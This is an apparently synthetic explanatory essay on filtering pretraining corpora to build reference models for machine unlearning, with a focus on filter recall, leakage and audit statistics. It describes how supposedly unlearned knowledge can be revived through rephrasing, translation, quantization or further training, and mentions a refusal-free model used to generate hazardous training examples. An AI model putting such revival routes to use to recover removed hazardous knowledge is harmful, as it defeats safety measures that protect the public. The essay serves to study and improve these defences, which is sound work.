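# Leakage in filtered training corpora and the reliability of knowledge-free reference models

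## What a knowledge-free reference model is and how knowledge still gets into it

A knowledge-free reference model is a language model that researchers train from scratch on a collection of text after removing one subject, such as a novelist's books or a branch of virology. The removed subject is called the target knowledge. The reference model serves as a baseline when somebody claims to have made another model forget the target knowledge, because the natural comparison is a model that was never trained on it.

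A filter that removes a subject from a few hundred million web pages will miss some pages on that subject and remove some pages on others. The reference model may therefore have somewhat more or less knowledge than it should, which introduces an error into any comparison of other models against it.

### How a model learns, and what it would mean to forget

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers arranged in layers that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Engineers train it on a collection of text called a corpus. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The *International AI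 Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these numbers, called weights, are the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes, and that the network learns patterns from examples, without hand-written instructions.

Nobody puts individual facts into a model, and no fact is stored in one particular place there. Training on a page about the Battle of Hastings changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and pages about Normandy, archery and English kings change many of the same weights. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) contrast this with the picture that lawyers and policymakers tend to have in mind. A company can delete a row from a database, but it cannot find one training example among the weights and delete it. It can instead train a new model without the example, at great expense.

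Unlearning is an attempt to avoid the expense by changing an existing model so that it loses chosen knowledge. The usual aim, which *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) credits to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, is for the changed model to behave as though it had never seen certain training data, called the forget set. The rest of the training data is the retain set. Much of the early interest came from European privacy law, since people with a right to erasure might want it to cover models trained on their data. Copyright and safety became reasons for interest later.

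### Why silence proves little

If a model used to answer questions about a subject and no longer does, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge and have only learned to refuse or answer badly. The two cases look alike from the outside.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) proposes a workable distinction between concealed and erased knowledge. Knowledge counts as concealed if a clever prompt, a password or some other trigger brings the answer back without changing the weights, and as erased if no such trigger works. The test is useful, but the distinction is less sharp than the terms suggest because, as the paper accepts, a little further training can restore some of the knowledge classed as erased. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, list other things that have revived supposedly forgotten answers: rephrasing the question, asking it in another language,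 and even quantization, which only stores the weights with fewer digits.

Testing harder and demanding lower scores would not solve the problem, because the lowest score is the wrong target. Suppose a test counts how many words a model's answer shares with the correct answer. A model that refuses every question scores close to zero, while a model that never saw the material scores higher because some of its guesses are partly right. This test alone would wrongly rank the refusing model as better at forgetting than a model with nothing to forget.

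### The case for a model that never saw the material

A reference model with no exposure to the subject being unlearned shows what score to expect without that knowledge. Suppose an unlearned model scores 34% on a test with four options per question, where blind guessing scores 25%. That score alone doesn't show whether unlearning succeeded, because general knowledge and common sense can rule out silly options. If the reference model also scores 34%, there is nothing left to remove. If it scores 27%, the seven-point difference needs explaining. Yoon and colleagues count an ability as a sign of remaining influence if the unlearned model has it and the reference lacks it. They say unlearning should leave alone any ability the reference has.

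In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) used several methods to make small networks that recognise handwritten digits forget one class of digit. They matched each network's average error on that class to the error of a network retrained without it. Even in this toy setting, the outputs still differed considerably between methods and from those of the retrained network. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods on benchmarks for language models and image generators. Methods with nearly perfect conventional scores failed to match the reference when the comparison covered the whole spread of possible outputs, and many left the model farther from the reference than it had been before unlearning. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) extends the argument to a model's internal representations,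 examining whether they too have changed as they would under retraining.

The ideal reference has a short definition. Write $D$ for the corpus, $F$ for the forget set and $\mathrm{Train}$ for the entire recipe: architecture, settings and amount of training. The ideal reference is then

$$\mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F),$$

the same model, made in the same way from the same text, minus the forget set. Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which the examples arrive, so two runs on identical text produce two somewhat different models. For this reason the formal definition that Yoon and colleagues adopt compares distributions. Unlearning is exact if its results follow the same probability distribution as the results of $\mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F)$, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within some stated tolerance. Any single reference model is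 one draw from that distribution, which is easy to forget when its score appears in a table as one number.

Filtering shortens a corpus, so giving a filtered model the same training as an unfiltered one requires some adjustment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on slightly more than one pass through the reduced text to match the unfiltered model's token count. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) replaced the removed text with documents drawn at random from the text it had kept.

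One objection to the standard is that few organisations can afford to retrain a large model to check a claim about it. Yoon and colleagues reply that the expense does not change what the claim means. Anyone who cannot afford the real reference should use the best substitute available, perhaps a smaller model or a checkpoint saved before training reached the forget set, and should state what it stands in for. This seems right, though it leaves open how good the substitute is. Another objection is that a model that never saw the material may invent answers about it. It may, but language models often invent answers about things they don't know, and a model that has really unlearned the material should be expected to do the same.

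### A forget set that nobody has

Making $D \setminus F$ is easy when the forget set is a list of files, such as everything one user uploaded. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for such cases. Most work on dangerous knowledge uses the word more broadly, for removing a subject, where there is no ready list of files to exclude.

Whether a retrained model is a sound reference depends on what unlearning was meant to remove. Suppose a deleted document has a close paraphrase elsewhere in the corpus, and the retrained model answers from that paraphrase. If the goal was to remove the influence of one document, the model is behaving correctly, as Yoon and colleagues say. If the goal was ignorance of the subject, the paraphrase belonged in the forget set too, and leaving it in the training data was an error.

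Nobody has the true forget set for a subject, partly because no one can read the whole corpus. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that good labels are expensive at this scale, so developers use keyword lists and small classifiers instead. They call the forget and retain distributions they define "idealized" and warn that the real ones may be unobtainable. Even someone who could read everything would still have to decide where the subject ends. Bogen and colleagues ask what it would take to remove Spiderman from a collection of pictures. Every official drawing would certainly have to go, but it is less clear whether a photograph of a child in a Halloween costume should. Removing anything to do with spiders, comic books or the colours red and blue would go too far, and there is no obvious place to stop in between.

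A researcher has only a filter's estimate of $F$. Two numbers describe this estimate, and a corpus of 1,000 documents, 50 of them about the target, can illustrate both.

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| About the target | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| About other things | 35 | 915 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Filter recall is the share of all target text that the filter removes, here 45 of 50 documents, or 90%. Filter precision is the share of the removed text that is target text, here 45 of 80 documents, or about 56%. The five target documents that the filter fails to remove are called missed text, and leakage is any target knowledge the model learns from them. The filter also removed 35 harmless documents by mistake, and over-removal is the resulting loss of permitted knowledge.

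Recall and precision trade off against each other. A stricter filter might remove 250 documents, 49 of them about the target. Recall rises to 98%, but precision falls below 20% because the filter also removes 201 harmless documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, a developer must either accept some missed text or give up useful data. Missed text seems the more obvious danger for a reference model, but a model made less capable by filtering is also a poor standard for comparison.

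A filter with high recall can still miss many documents. At the rates in the table, it would miss two million target documents in a corpus of 400 million. Whether they matter depends on their content, since five passing mentions may teach a model nothing, while one good textbook could teach it most of the subject. Recall is also harder to measure in a real project, where the true total, 50 in the table, is unknown. Precision is fairly easy to estimate by reading a sample of what the filter removed, but estimating recall requires searching for target text in everything it kept.

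### How the knowledge gets in

Suppose the target is chess, and the filter looks for English chess words and gives each document one score.

The simplest failure is when the filter misses a whole document. Suppose a bad scan of a chess club's old newsletter turned "chess" into "che55" and "bishop" into "b1shop". The filter misses the garbled words, and the entire newsletter goes into the training text.

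Target passages also appear inside harmless documents. For example, a four-hundred-page family memoir might include two pages in which a grandfather teaches a girl how chess pieces move. Those two pages hardly change the memoir's overall score. The table above doesn't account for such a document because it treats each one as either entirely about chess or not about it at all. *DETER* (2026), which deals with medical text, discusses a finer kind of filtering that removes single spans from documents that a document-level filter has kept. Without something like it, we have to either discard the whole memoir or keep the chess lesson.

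Knowledge also gets in through rewordings and translations. A Spanish page can set out the full rules of chess, using *torre*, *alfil* and *caballo*, without containing any word on an English filter list.

A model can also gain knowledge without reading any target text. Newspapers write that peace talks have reached a stalemate, meaning that neither side can win. A model that has read enough of these reports but nothing about chess may correctly answer that a stalemated game is a draw. This is inferred knowledge, a correct answer worked out from text that the filter was right to keep. In a more serious case given by Bogen and colleagues, one can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary school chemistry course, yet hardly anyone would want to delete school chemistry.

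Inferred knowledge differs from leakage because the ideal reference, $\mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F)$, would have it too. A perfect filter would also have kept the newspapers, so a model trained on the filtered data would make the same inference. The ideal reference therefore does not match the popular picture of a model with no knowledge of chess, and a correct answer to the stalemate question from an unlearned model is not a failure of unlearning. Leakage comes from text the filter missed, which the ideal reference would never have seen. A correct answer alone does not show whether it came from inference or from missed text.

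Over-removal has the opposite effect to leakage. A chess filter that removes text mentioning bishops, knights, queens and castles will also remove a good deal of medieval history. The reference model then learns less about the Middle Ages, which is a loss in itself. It may also fail a question on how chess came to Europe because it lacks that history, when a model trained on perfectly filtered text would have made a decent guess.

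Residual capability is whatever the finished reference can still do on the target subject, from any of these causes. The causes can mask one another. A reference with some leakage and some over-removal might, by luck, match the ideal one's score on one test but not on the next.

The usefulness of a knowledge-free reference model as a standard depends on two questions. The first is how much of the excluded knowledge the model still has, and how that knowledge got in. The second is whether this remaining knowledge makes another model's unlearning look better or worse than it is, and by how much. A short formula for the bias can answer the second question, but it needs numbers that come from answering the first.

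## Building the filter: keyword lists, classifiers and thresholds

Keyword lists and small classifiers take little enough compute to run on a whole corpus, but each misses certain kinds of text. For a reference model, these gaps matter more than average accuracy because they determine which topics remain in the training data.

### A list of 6,178 terms

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter around WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The test's makers also supply two collections of biomedical papers, 24,453 on the target subject and 66,360 on general biology. The researchers set some of these papers aside to check the filter and made a keyword list from 15,231 of the target papers.

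They used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to extract from each paper scientific terms that ordinary writing is unlikely to contain. They then used the same model to check that each term, taken alone, was related to biological risk. They kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers, a cutoff they chose by trying several values on held-out papers. The final list has 6,178 terms.

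The 40% threshold is lenient. General biology papers outnumber target papers by almost four to one in the training collection, so a term equally common in both would have about 21% of its occurrences in target papers. To reach 40%, a term needs to be only roughly 2.6 times as common in target papers as in general ones. Most uses of a listed term can therefore be harmless, and the printed sample of the list includes "bioinformatics", the name of an academic field.

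The filter searches every document for these terms and keeps any document with only one match. The keyword-only version, which O'Brien and colleagues call the strong filter, removes every document with two or more listed terms. (One sentence of the paper has "more than two", which would matter to anyone reproducing the counts.) This rule removed 8.42% of the documents for pretraining, the long main phase of training, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million. It also removed 9.36% of the documents for annealing, a short final phase with a larger share of scientific text.

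Keyword matching takes very little compute, and its mistakes are easy to predict. A list of disease terms can match a notice asking people to cover their coughs. A chess list would miss a page that explained the game without using its vocabulary, and it could miss a badly scanned newsletter in which the chess terms are garbled.

### Adding a classifier

To lose fewer harmless documents, O'Brien and colleagues added a classifier, a network that scores from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be about the target. They used ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that, unlike a text generator, uses the words on both sides of each position. They trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, roughly a third of them about the target.

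Papers alone would have been poor training examples, because the web also holds lectures, news stories and exams. The researchers therefore used a language model to rewrite every target paper in those three forms. They also added tens of thousands of web pages that had matched the keyword list, and used Llama to label them.

Many documents are longer than the 8,192 tokens that ModernBERT can process at once. The program cuts these into chunks, scores every chunk and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. Chunking helps with documents like a family memoir that contains a two-page chess lesson. The lesson is half a percent of the book but might be an eighth of one chunk, so it is more likely to raise that chunk's score. But a long harmless document also has many more chances of being removed by accident.

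The choice of threshold changes the result a great deal, as the annealing documents show.

| Rule for removing a document | Share removed |
|---|---:|
| Two or more listed terms | 9.36% |
| Two or more listed terms, and a classifier score above 0.0105 | 4.96% |
| Two or more listed terms, and a classifier score above 0.5 | 2.02% |

The gap was even wider in the pretraining documents. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 0.94% of them, compared with 8.42% for keywords alone. About eight in nine documents that matched the keyword list went back into the training text.

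A threshold of 0.5 looks natural, since it removes whatever is more likely than not to be target text. It makes sense only if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose that keeping a target document does $c$ times as much harm as removing a harmless one. The filter should then remove any document whose probability $p$ of being target text satisfies

$$p\,c > 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

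A threshold of 0.0105 corresponds to $c \approx 94$. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, which is a big assumption, this threshold would imply that one missed document is as bad as 94 wrongful removals. The researchers did not derive the threshold this way. They report settling on this value, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents, and keeping further tuning to a minimum for fear of overfitting. Knowing the share of text removed does not establish the filter's recall.

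Some of the removals were odd even after the classifier's review. O'Brien and colleagues' examples include an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a news story about oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. Another is a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring. The researchers note that they had trained the classifier only on English. A reference model made with this filter would lack information it should have about 2020, much of it unrelated to virology.

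### Why the classifier can only add misses

The classifier scores only the documents that matched the keyword list. The other 91.58% of documents in the pretraining corpus, about 375 million, go straight into the training text, so even a perfect classifier would miss any target document among them. The classifier can restore documents that the keyword list wrongly flagged, but it can also release target documents that the list had caught.

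Write $R_K$ for the recall of the keyword list, and $R_{C|K}$ for the share of the target documents reaching the classifier that the classifier removes. The recall of the whole filter is

$$R = R_K \times R_{C|K} \le R_K.$$

O'Brien and colleagues measured a keyword recall of about 98% on labelled documents. If the classifier then caught 95% of the target documents sent to it, the whole filter's recall would be about 93%. The share of target documents missed would rise from about 2% to almost 7%, though precision would probably improve a good deal. The researchers themselves describe the trade-off as fewer false positives but more false negatives.

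Removing a document only when both tests flag it produces the inequality above. Removing it when either test flags it has the opposite effect, because a target document then gets through only if both tests miss it. Running the classifier on every document would make this second rule possible, but it would take more computing. As built, the most compute-intensive version of the filter added 0.83% to the computing needed to train the model. It avoided a larger increase by running the classifier on only one document in ten.

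The cruder filter, the keyword rule alone, is safer if leakage is the main worry. A company building a product might reasonably accept a few missed documents to preserve its model's knowledge of biology. Anyone building a reference model should train at least one version with the keyword rule alone and treat over-removal as a separate problem.

### Six other ways to recognise a document

Keyword lists and fine-tuned classifiers are two of several ways to build a filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared six methods for filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each method scores documents, and the filter removes those above a threshold.

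String matching against a list of names that warrant caution is the method that takes the least compute. It scores a document by the density of those names, whereas O'Brien's rule checks whether at least two appear. Two listed names in a four-hundred-page book would meet O'Brien's rule but barely raise the density score. A page that uses none of the names scores zero, however much relevant information it contains.

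FastText, a simple and very fast classifier, uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It learns from labelled examples which of these tend to occur in harmful documents. If the target were chess, it could learn that "opening theory" is better evidence than "opening". It ignores word order beyond these pairs, so it cannot use a clue three sentences away to work out what an ambiguous phrase means.

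Holdout loss uses two language models. One is an ordinary base model, and the other is a "canary" that the researchers specialised on harmful text, either by further training or by putting harmful documents in its prompt. If $L(x)$ is a model's average error in predicting the tokens of document $x$, the score is in essence

$$s(x) = L_{\text{base}}(x) - L_{\text{canary}}(x).$$

A large difference means that training on harmful text made this document much easier to predict. The method needs no word list, so it could flag a page that avoids the usual terms. However, the specialised model also learns the style of the harmful text, so a harmless paper in the same dry prose might score high, while a chatty forum post containing harmful information might score low.

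Chen and colleagues call the remaining methods constitutional classifiers, after the written "constitution" that defines harmful content. In the prompted version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives these rules and flags whatever violates them. The researchers tried two sets of rules with different emphases, which brings the number of methods to six. For the fine-tuned version, they trained a much smaller model on labelled examples. Both kinds of classifier can use context and can often recognise rewordings, but they depend on the rules or examples people gave them, so they can easily miss a branch of the subject that those don't cover.

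Chen and colleagues compared most of these methods by F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The filter described earlier, with 90% recall and about 56% precision, has an F1 of 0.69. A filter with 56% recall and 90% precision would have the same F1 but be far worse for a reference model. On documents the researchers generated, the prompted classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned one scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they used the small model to scan it.

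They also tried combining the small model with the list of names, so that either test could flag a document, but this did not consistently help. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the filter worse, and the model trained on the resulting text did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filter. The researchers call this somewhat surprising and suggest that real web documents differ from their generated ones. If the prompted classifier was reviewing what the small model had flagged, as "2-step" suggests, the inequality above would partly explain the worse filtering, since such a step can only release documents. It cannot explain why the result was worse than no filtering, which may be partly noise.

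In the end they used the fine-tuned classifier alone, and they highlight a threshold of 0.939. This doesn't show that the filter is more lenient than one with a threshold of 0.0105, because the two classifiers were trained on different data and their scores aren't on a common scale. An outsider can learn little from a threshold without the share of text removed or, better, the recall it produces.

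### Filtering tokens instead of documents

All of these filters keep or remove whole documents, so removing the memoir's two-page chess lesson means removing the whole memoir. This counts as a correct removal when measured by document, but measured by page its precision is only 0.5%. Catching more such books means lowering the threshold until very small traces of chess trigger removal, which will also remove many books that contain no lesson.

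Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall an early sign that such fragments can teach a model something. Radford and others had trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on English documents that contained occasional scraps of French, and found that they could get it to produce some basic French.

Rathi and Radford therefore filter tokens. They wanted to remove medical content while keeping neighbouring biology. To avoid labelling millions of words by hand, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity inside a language model into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as references to health. Other language models wrote a description of each feature and sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions,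 the researchers had about 600 medical ones.

A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it at least four standard deviations above their average. The filter requires two because a general health feature may also respond to biochemistry. The label then spreads to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature is active, and this repeats until no new tokens are labelled. Without this step, the filter might remove "catheter" but leave "insert the".

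Running this procedure on a full corpus would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used it to label training examples for a small classifier. Whether "virus" belongs to medicine or computing may depend on words that come later, so the classifier needs context from both directions. They trained one small language model to read forwards and another to read backwards, joined the two models' internal representations and fitted a simple classifier on top. The final version has 224 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Its F1 was 0.856 on validation data and 0.894 on a test set of web documents. ModernBERT-Large, with 395 million parameters, reached 0.812 on the same test set when they used it in the same way, without retraining its internal weights. O'Brien and colleagues retrained those weights for a different task, so this result doesn't mean that their classifier was weak.

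For comparison, the researchers built a document-level classifier on the same small model, and it scored higher, at 0.922 and 0.941. These scores don't show that document filtering is more accurate, because the labels came from a different source and judging whether a page is mostly medical is easier than judging which of its words are. To compare the filters fairly, the researchers trained 521-million-parameter models on text filtered by each method, with thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced the models' ability to predict medical text equally, token filtering did less damage to their ability to predict biology text.

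The gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the best form of token filtering was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both figures depend on one subject and one family of models, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to the choice of threshold.

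Once the classifier has flagged a token, the filter can either mask its loss or remove it. In loss masking, the token stays in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict it. In removal, a neutral marker replaces the token, and the model isn't trained to predict the marker either. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but it also lets the model use flagged tokens to predict what follows. For example, if a flagged sentence explains how a rook moves and the next, unflagged sentence has a girl sliding her rook across the board, the model can predict the second sentence better by using the rule in the first, and training will strengthen that connection. Rathi and Radford raise this concern, and their results support it. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the largest models trained with removal needed about four times as much further training on medical text as those trained with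 masking.

Removal is therefore the better choice for a reference model, although the model then trains on text with missing tokens, which no ordinary model does. Even perfect labels would miss something, because the classifier identifies tokens that express medical knowledge, while the aim is to remove tokens that give a model medical ability. Rathi and Radford point out that some text may give a model this ability without being recognisably medical.

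### Filling the gap

A filtered corpus needs topping up if the reference is to get as much training as other models. If $\hat F$ is the text the filter removed and $S$ is the substitute text, the researcher really trains

$$\mathrm{Train}\big((D \setminus \hat F) \cup S\big).$$

The choice of $S$ can change both how much the reference leaks and how much harmless knowledge it lacks.

The simplest way to replace the removed text is to repeat some of the kept text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their strong filter. If the removed documents were of average length, a model would train on about 9% of the remaining text twice. Chen and colleagues instead started from a larger pool, so the filtered and unfiltered sets had the same number of examples. This avoids repetition, but the filtered model trains on some documents that the unfiltered model does not, so the two may differ slightly on subjects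 unrelated to the filter.

Both methods reduce the share of scientific text in the training data, because much of what a biology filter removes is scientific. To avoid this in the annealing phase of their weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that had matched the keyword list but passed the classifier. These substitutes are mostly close to the filtered subject but, if the classifier was accurate, not part of it, and they keep the proportion of scientific text roughly constant.

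Filling the gap left by removed documents with repeats of the approved ones can increase a reference model's exposure to target text, because the target documents that the classifier misses are among those it approves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents match the keyword list, and the classifier removes 50 of them and approves the other 50. Suppose also that 3 of the approved documents are really target documents, and that the 900 documents without a match contain 1 more. The kept text then has 4 target documents in 950. Filling the gap with 50 random documents from the kept text adds 0.2 exposures to target text on average. Filling it with the 50 approved documents adds 3, so the model sees target text 7 times instead of about 4.

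Random substitutes, by contrast, add little leakage but leave the model weaker in biology, so a low score on the target may partly reflect missing background. Using scientific documents that contain no listed term, such as papers on botany or geology, would restore some of the scientific text without drawing on the classifier's doubtful cases. It would not restore the biology closest to the target, which probably can't be restored safely without a better filter.

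### What developers have disclosed

Large AI companies also filter their training text, so their models could in principle serve as references. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that several developers had mentioned such filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. "They are incredibly secretive," Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the paper, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). According to OpenAI's documentation for its open-weights model, quoted in the same article, the company reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

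The 2026 documents are hardly more informative. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data, but gives no recall figure for this filtering and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does not mention a pretraining filter. It describes filters on users' requests, which change what the model will answer but not its knowledge. Meta lists training data filtering as the earliest of the protections in its Muse Spark model, but this does not establish how much the filter catches. Other companies' documents may contain a recall figure.

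Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. That is a fair complaint from a company that wants to give only some customers access to advanced biology. A reference model, however, is supposed to have one fixed set of capabilities, and somebody needs to establish what they are. The research models are more useful for that purpose than the commercial ones, because O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code and withheld only the text that the filter had removed.

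## Measuring how much the filter misses

O'Brien and colleagues report that their keyword list caught 98.02% of the target documents in one test and 98.21% in another. They infer that it probably removes the vast majority of target documents. Shilov and colleagues repeat the second result, 98% recall at 44% precision, without qualification. Both recall figures are correct for the test documents, but they don't establish how much target text the list misses on the open web, which supplied the whole pretraining corpus.

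### Where the 98% comes from

The test that gave 98.02% recall used 2,444 scientific papers with expert labels and 7,338 rewrites of those papers as lectures, exams and articles. The list flagged about 9,588 of these 9,782 target documents, with a precision of 58%. The papers were held out, so the test fairly measures how well the list recognises new papers from the same collection. The rewrites make the test look broader than it is, because a language model that turns a virology paper into a lecture will probably keep many of its technical terms, and the filter needs only two to flag a document.

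The researchers then added 7,664 web pages that Llama had labelled, 1,027 of them about the target. Recall rose slightly, to 98.21%, as if the list worked at least as well on web pages as on papers. But the researchers had taken these pages from documents that the keyword list had already flagged. A page that the list missed could not get into the test, so the list was bound to score 100% on the web pages. The published counts agree:

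$$\frac{9{,}588 + 1{,}027}{9{,}782 + 1{,}027} = \frac{10{,}615}{10{,}809} \approx 98.21\%.$$

The fall in precision is also consistent with every harmless web page being flagged. In the test without web pages, 9,588 correct flags at 58.28% precision imply about 6,864 false alarms. The test with web pages had 10,615 correct flags. If all 6,637 harmless web pages are added to the false alarms, the total is 24,116 flags and precision is 44.02%, which matches the published figure.

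The list would therefore have scored the same 98.21% if it missed half of all the target pages on the web. Its recall on the web may be high, since the rule requires only two matches from a list of 6,178 terms, but this test doesn't measure it.

Llama's labels are more useful for estimating precision. Across the training, validation and test sets, Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged web pages and judged 8,538 of them, or 11.4%, to be about the target. If those pages are a fair sample, the list's precision on the web is closer to 11% than to the 44% measured on a test set in which more than a third of the documents were about the target. At 11.4% precision, about 3.9 million of the 34.5 million pretraining documents that the list flagged would be about the target. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removes nearly the same number, 3.85 million documents (0.94% of the corpus). This agreement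 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the classifier learned partly from Llama's labels.

### Other tests, other samples

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of the same model without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from a test of hazardous knowledge. The classifier that scored highest on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96, made the real filter worse when the researchers added it as a second step.

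The researchers attribute this partly to the difference between generated and real documents. They also suggest that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. The generated test seems easy, because the best classifier, Sonnet, was sorting text that Sonnet had written in answer to two quite different sets of questions. Real web pages rarely fall into such distinct groups. The researchers also read samples of real documents that their filter had flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This is a good check on precision, but it can't detect documents that the filter missed.

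Tests on real web pages tend to give lower figures. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had two experts label each of 491 web pages for toxic content, such as the promotion of hatred or self-harm. Perspective API, a tool for scoring toxicity, caught 51% of the toxic pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 79% with the researchers' best prompt, which they had tuned for that model. Google's smaller Gemma 2 caught only 23% with the same prompt. Toxicity is a different target from a scientific subject, and perhaps a vaguer one, so these numbers don't transfer directly to a biology filter.

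Even these figures may be too high. The researchers used a deliberately broad prompt to pick out about 50,000 possibly harmful pages from a million random ones, and drew most of the test pages from those. Any toxic page that the broad prompt missed therefore had little chance of entering the test. The broad prompt did catch all of the roughly 200 pages they had found through search engines to check it, but pages that turn up in a search for a topic are likely to be the easy ones. The researchers then trained a smaller model on the best prompt's labels and reported a recall of 81%, measured against more of those labels. If the smaller model also misses whatever the best prompt misses, its recall on toxic pages is closer to $0.79 \times 0.81$, or 64%.

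*RedSage* (2026), which describes a language model for cybersecurity, reports a classifier that collects cybersecurity text from FineWeb, a large public web corpus. On validation data, the classifier had 90.2% recall, 93.8% precision and 97.3% accuracy. These figures imply that about 17% of the validation documents were about cybersecurity and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the rest. On FineWeb, it flagged only about 0.77% of the corpus, which is less than false alarms alone would have produced at the validation rate. The false-alarm rate was evidently lower on FineWeb, so there is no particular reason to expect that recall stayed at 90.2%.

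Rathi and Radford come closer to a suitable test. They scored their medical classifiers on educational web pages and don't describe preselecting those pages with a keyword list. But they report F1, and the document classifier's score of 0.941 is compatible with any recall between 89% and 100%. The labels came from Claude Sonnet 4, so the score measures agreement with Claude, including agreement on any mistakes the classifier learned from it.

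Another approach is to check one filter against several others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) did this for a classifier that removes low-quality text. The classifier removed 45% of all sentences but left 69.3% of those that other filters classed as harmful, so harmful sentences were more likely to remain than sentences overall. This comparison can expose a bad filter, but it doesn't count harmful text that all the filters miss.

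### Labelling a sample of what passed

To learn what a filter misses, someone has to check documents it let through. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from the flagged documents cannot replace this check. They write about searches in which a filter selects documents for people to read, as in a lawsuit, but the same mathematics applies to a filter that selects documents to remove.

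To prove this, they suppose that an auditor has labelled every flagged document and none of the others. Two corpora could then have identical text and identical labels on the flagged documents, even though none of the passed documents is about the target in the first corpus and all of them are in the second. The auditor has the same information about each corpus, so must give the same upper limit for both. To be valid for both, that limit must allow for every passed document being about the target. This is implausible for a real corpus, but ruling it out requires labels from the passed documents or an assumption about them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also warn against treating target documents found only among the flagged ones as a sample of all target documents, which is the flaw in the 98.21% figure.

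The sound procedure is to draw $n$ passed documents at random and label them. Suppose none is about the target. If the true share of target documents among those that passed is $\eta$, the chance of this result is $(1-\eta)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit:

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. O'Brien's keyword list passed about 375.4 million pretraining documents. If an auditor labelled 10,000 of them and found no target text, the number of misses could still be as high as

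$$\frac{3}{10{,}000} \times 375.4 \text{ million} \approx 113{,}000.$$

One target document in the sample would raise the limit to about 178,000, and two would raise it to about 236,000.

Whether 113,000 misses is a lot depends on how many target documents the filter caught, so the same perfect result on 10,000 labels can support opposite conclusions. If the filter caught 3.85 million, recall is at least 97% and the misses are a small share of the total, though a model might still learn something from them. If the subject is much narrower and the filter caught only 50,000, recall could be as low as 31%, which would ruin the reference model.

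A narrow subject therefore needs a much larger audit. If the filter caught 50,000 documents, showing that its recall is at least 95% means showing that it missed no more than about 2,600. That takes some 430,000 labels, even if none of the labeled documents contains target text. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit must label on the order of $N_0/m$ documents to rule out $m$ misses among the $N_0$ that passed the filter, even if it uses each label to decide which document to inspect next.

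Auditors also need to measure how much target text the filter catches, because a filter with low precision catches far less target text than it removes. This requires another random sample, drawn from the flagged documents. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's worked example, a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. An auditor labels 300 of the passed sentences and finds none relevant, then labels 500 of the flagged sentences and finds 100 relevant. The point estimate of recall is 100%, but the lower bound at 95% confidence is only 85%.

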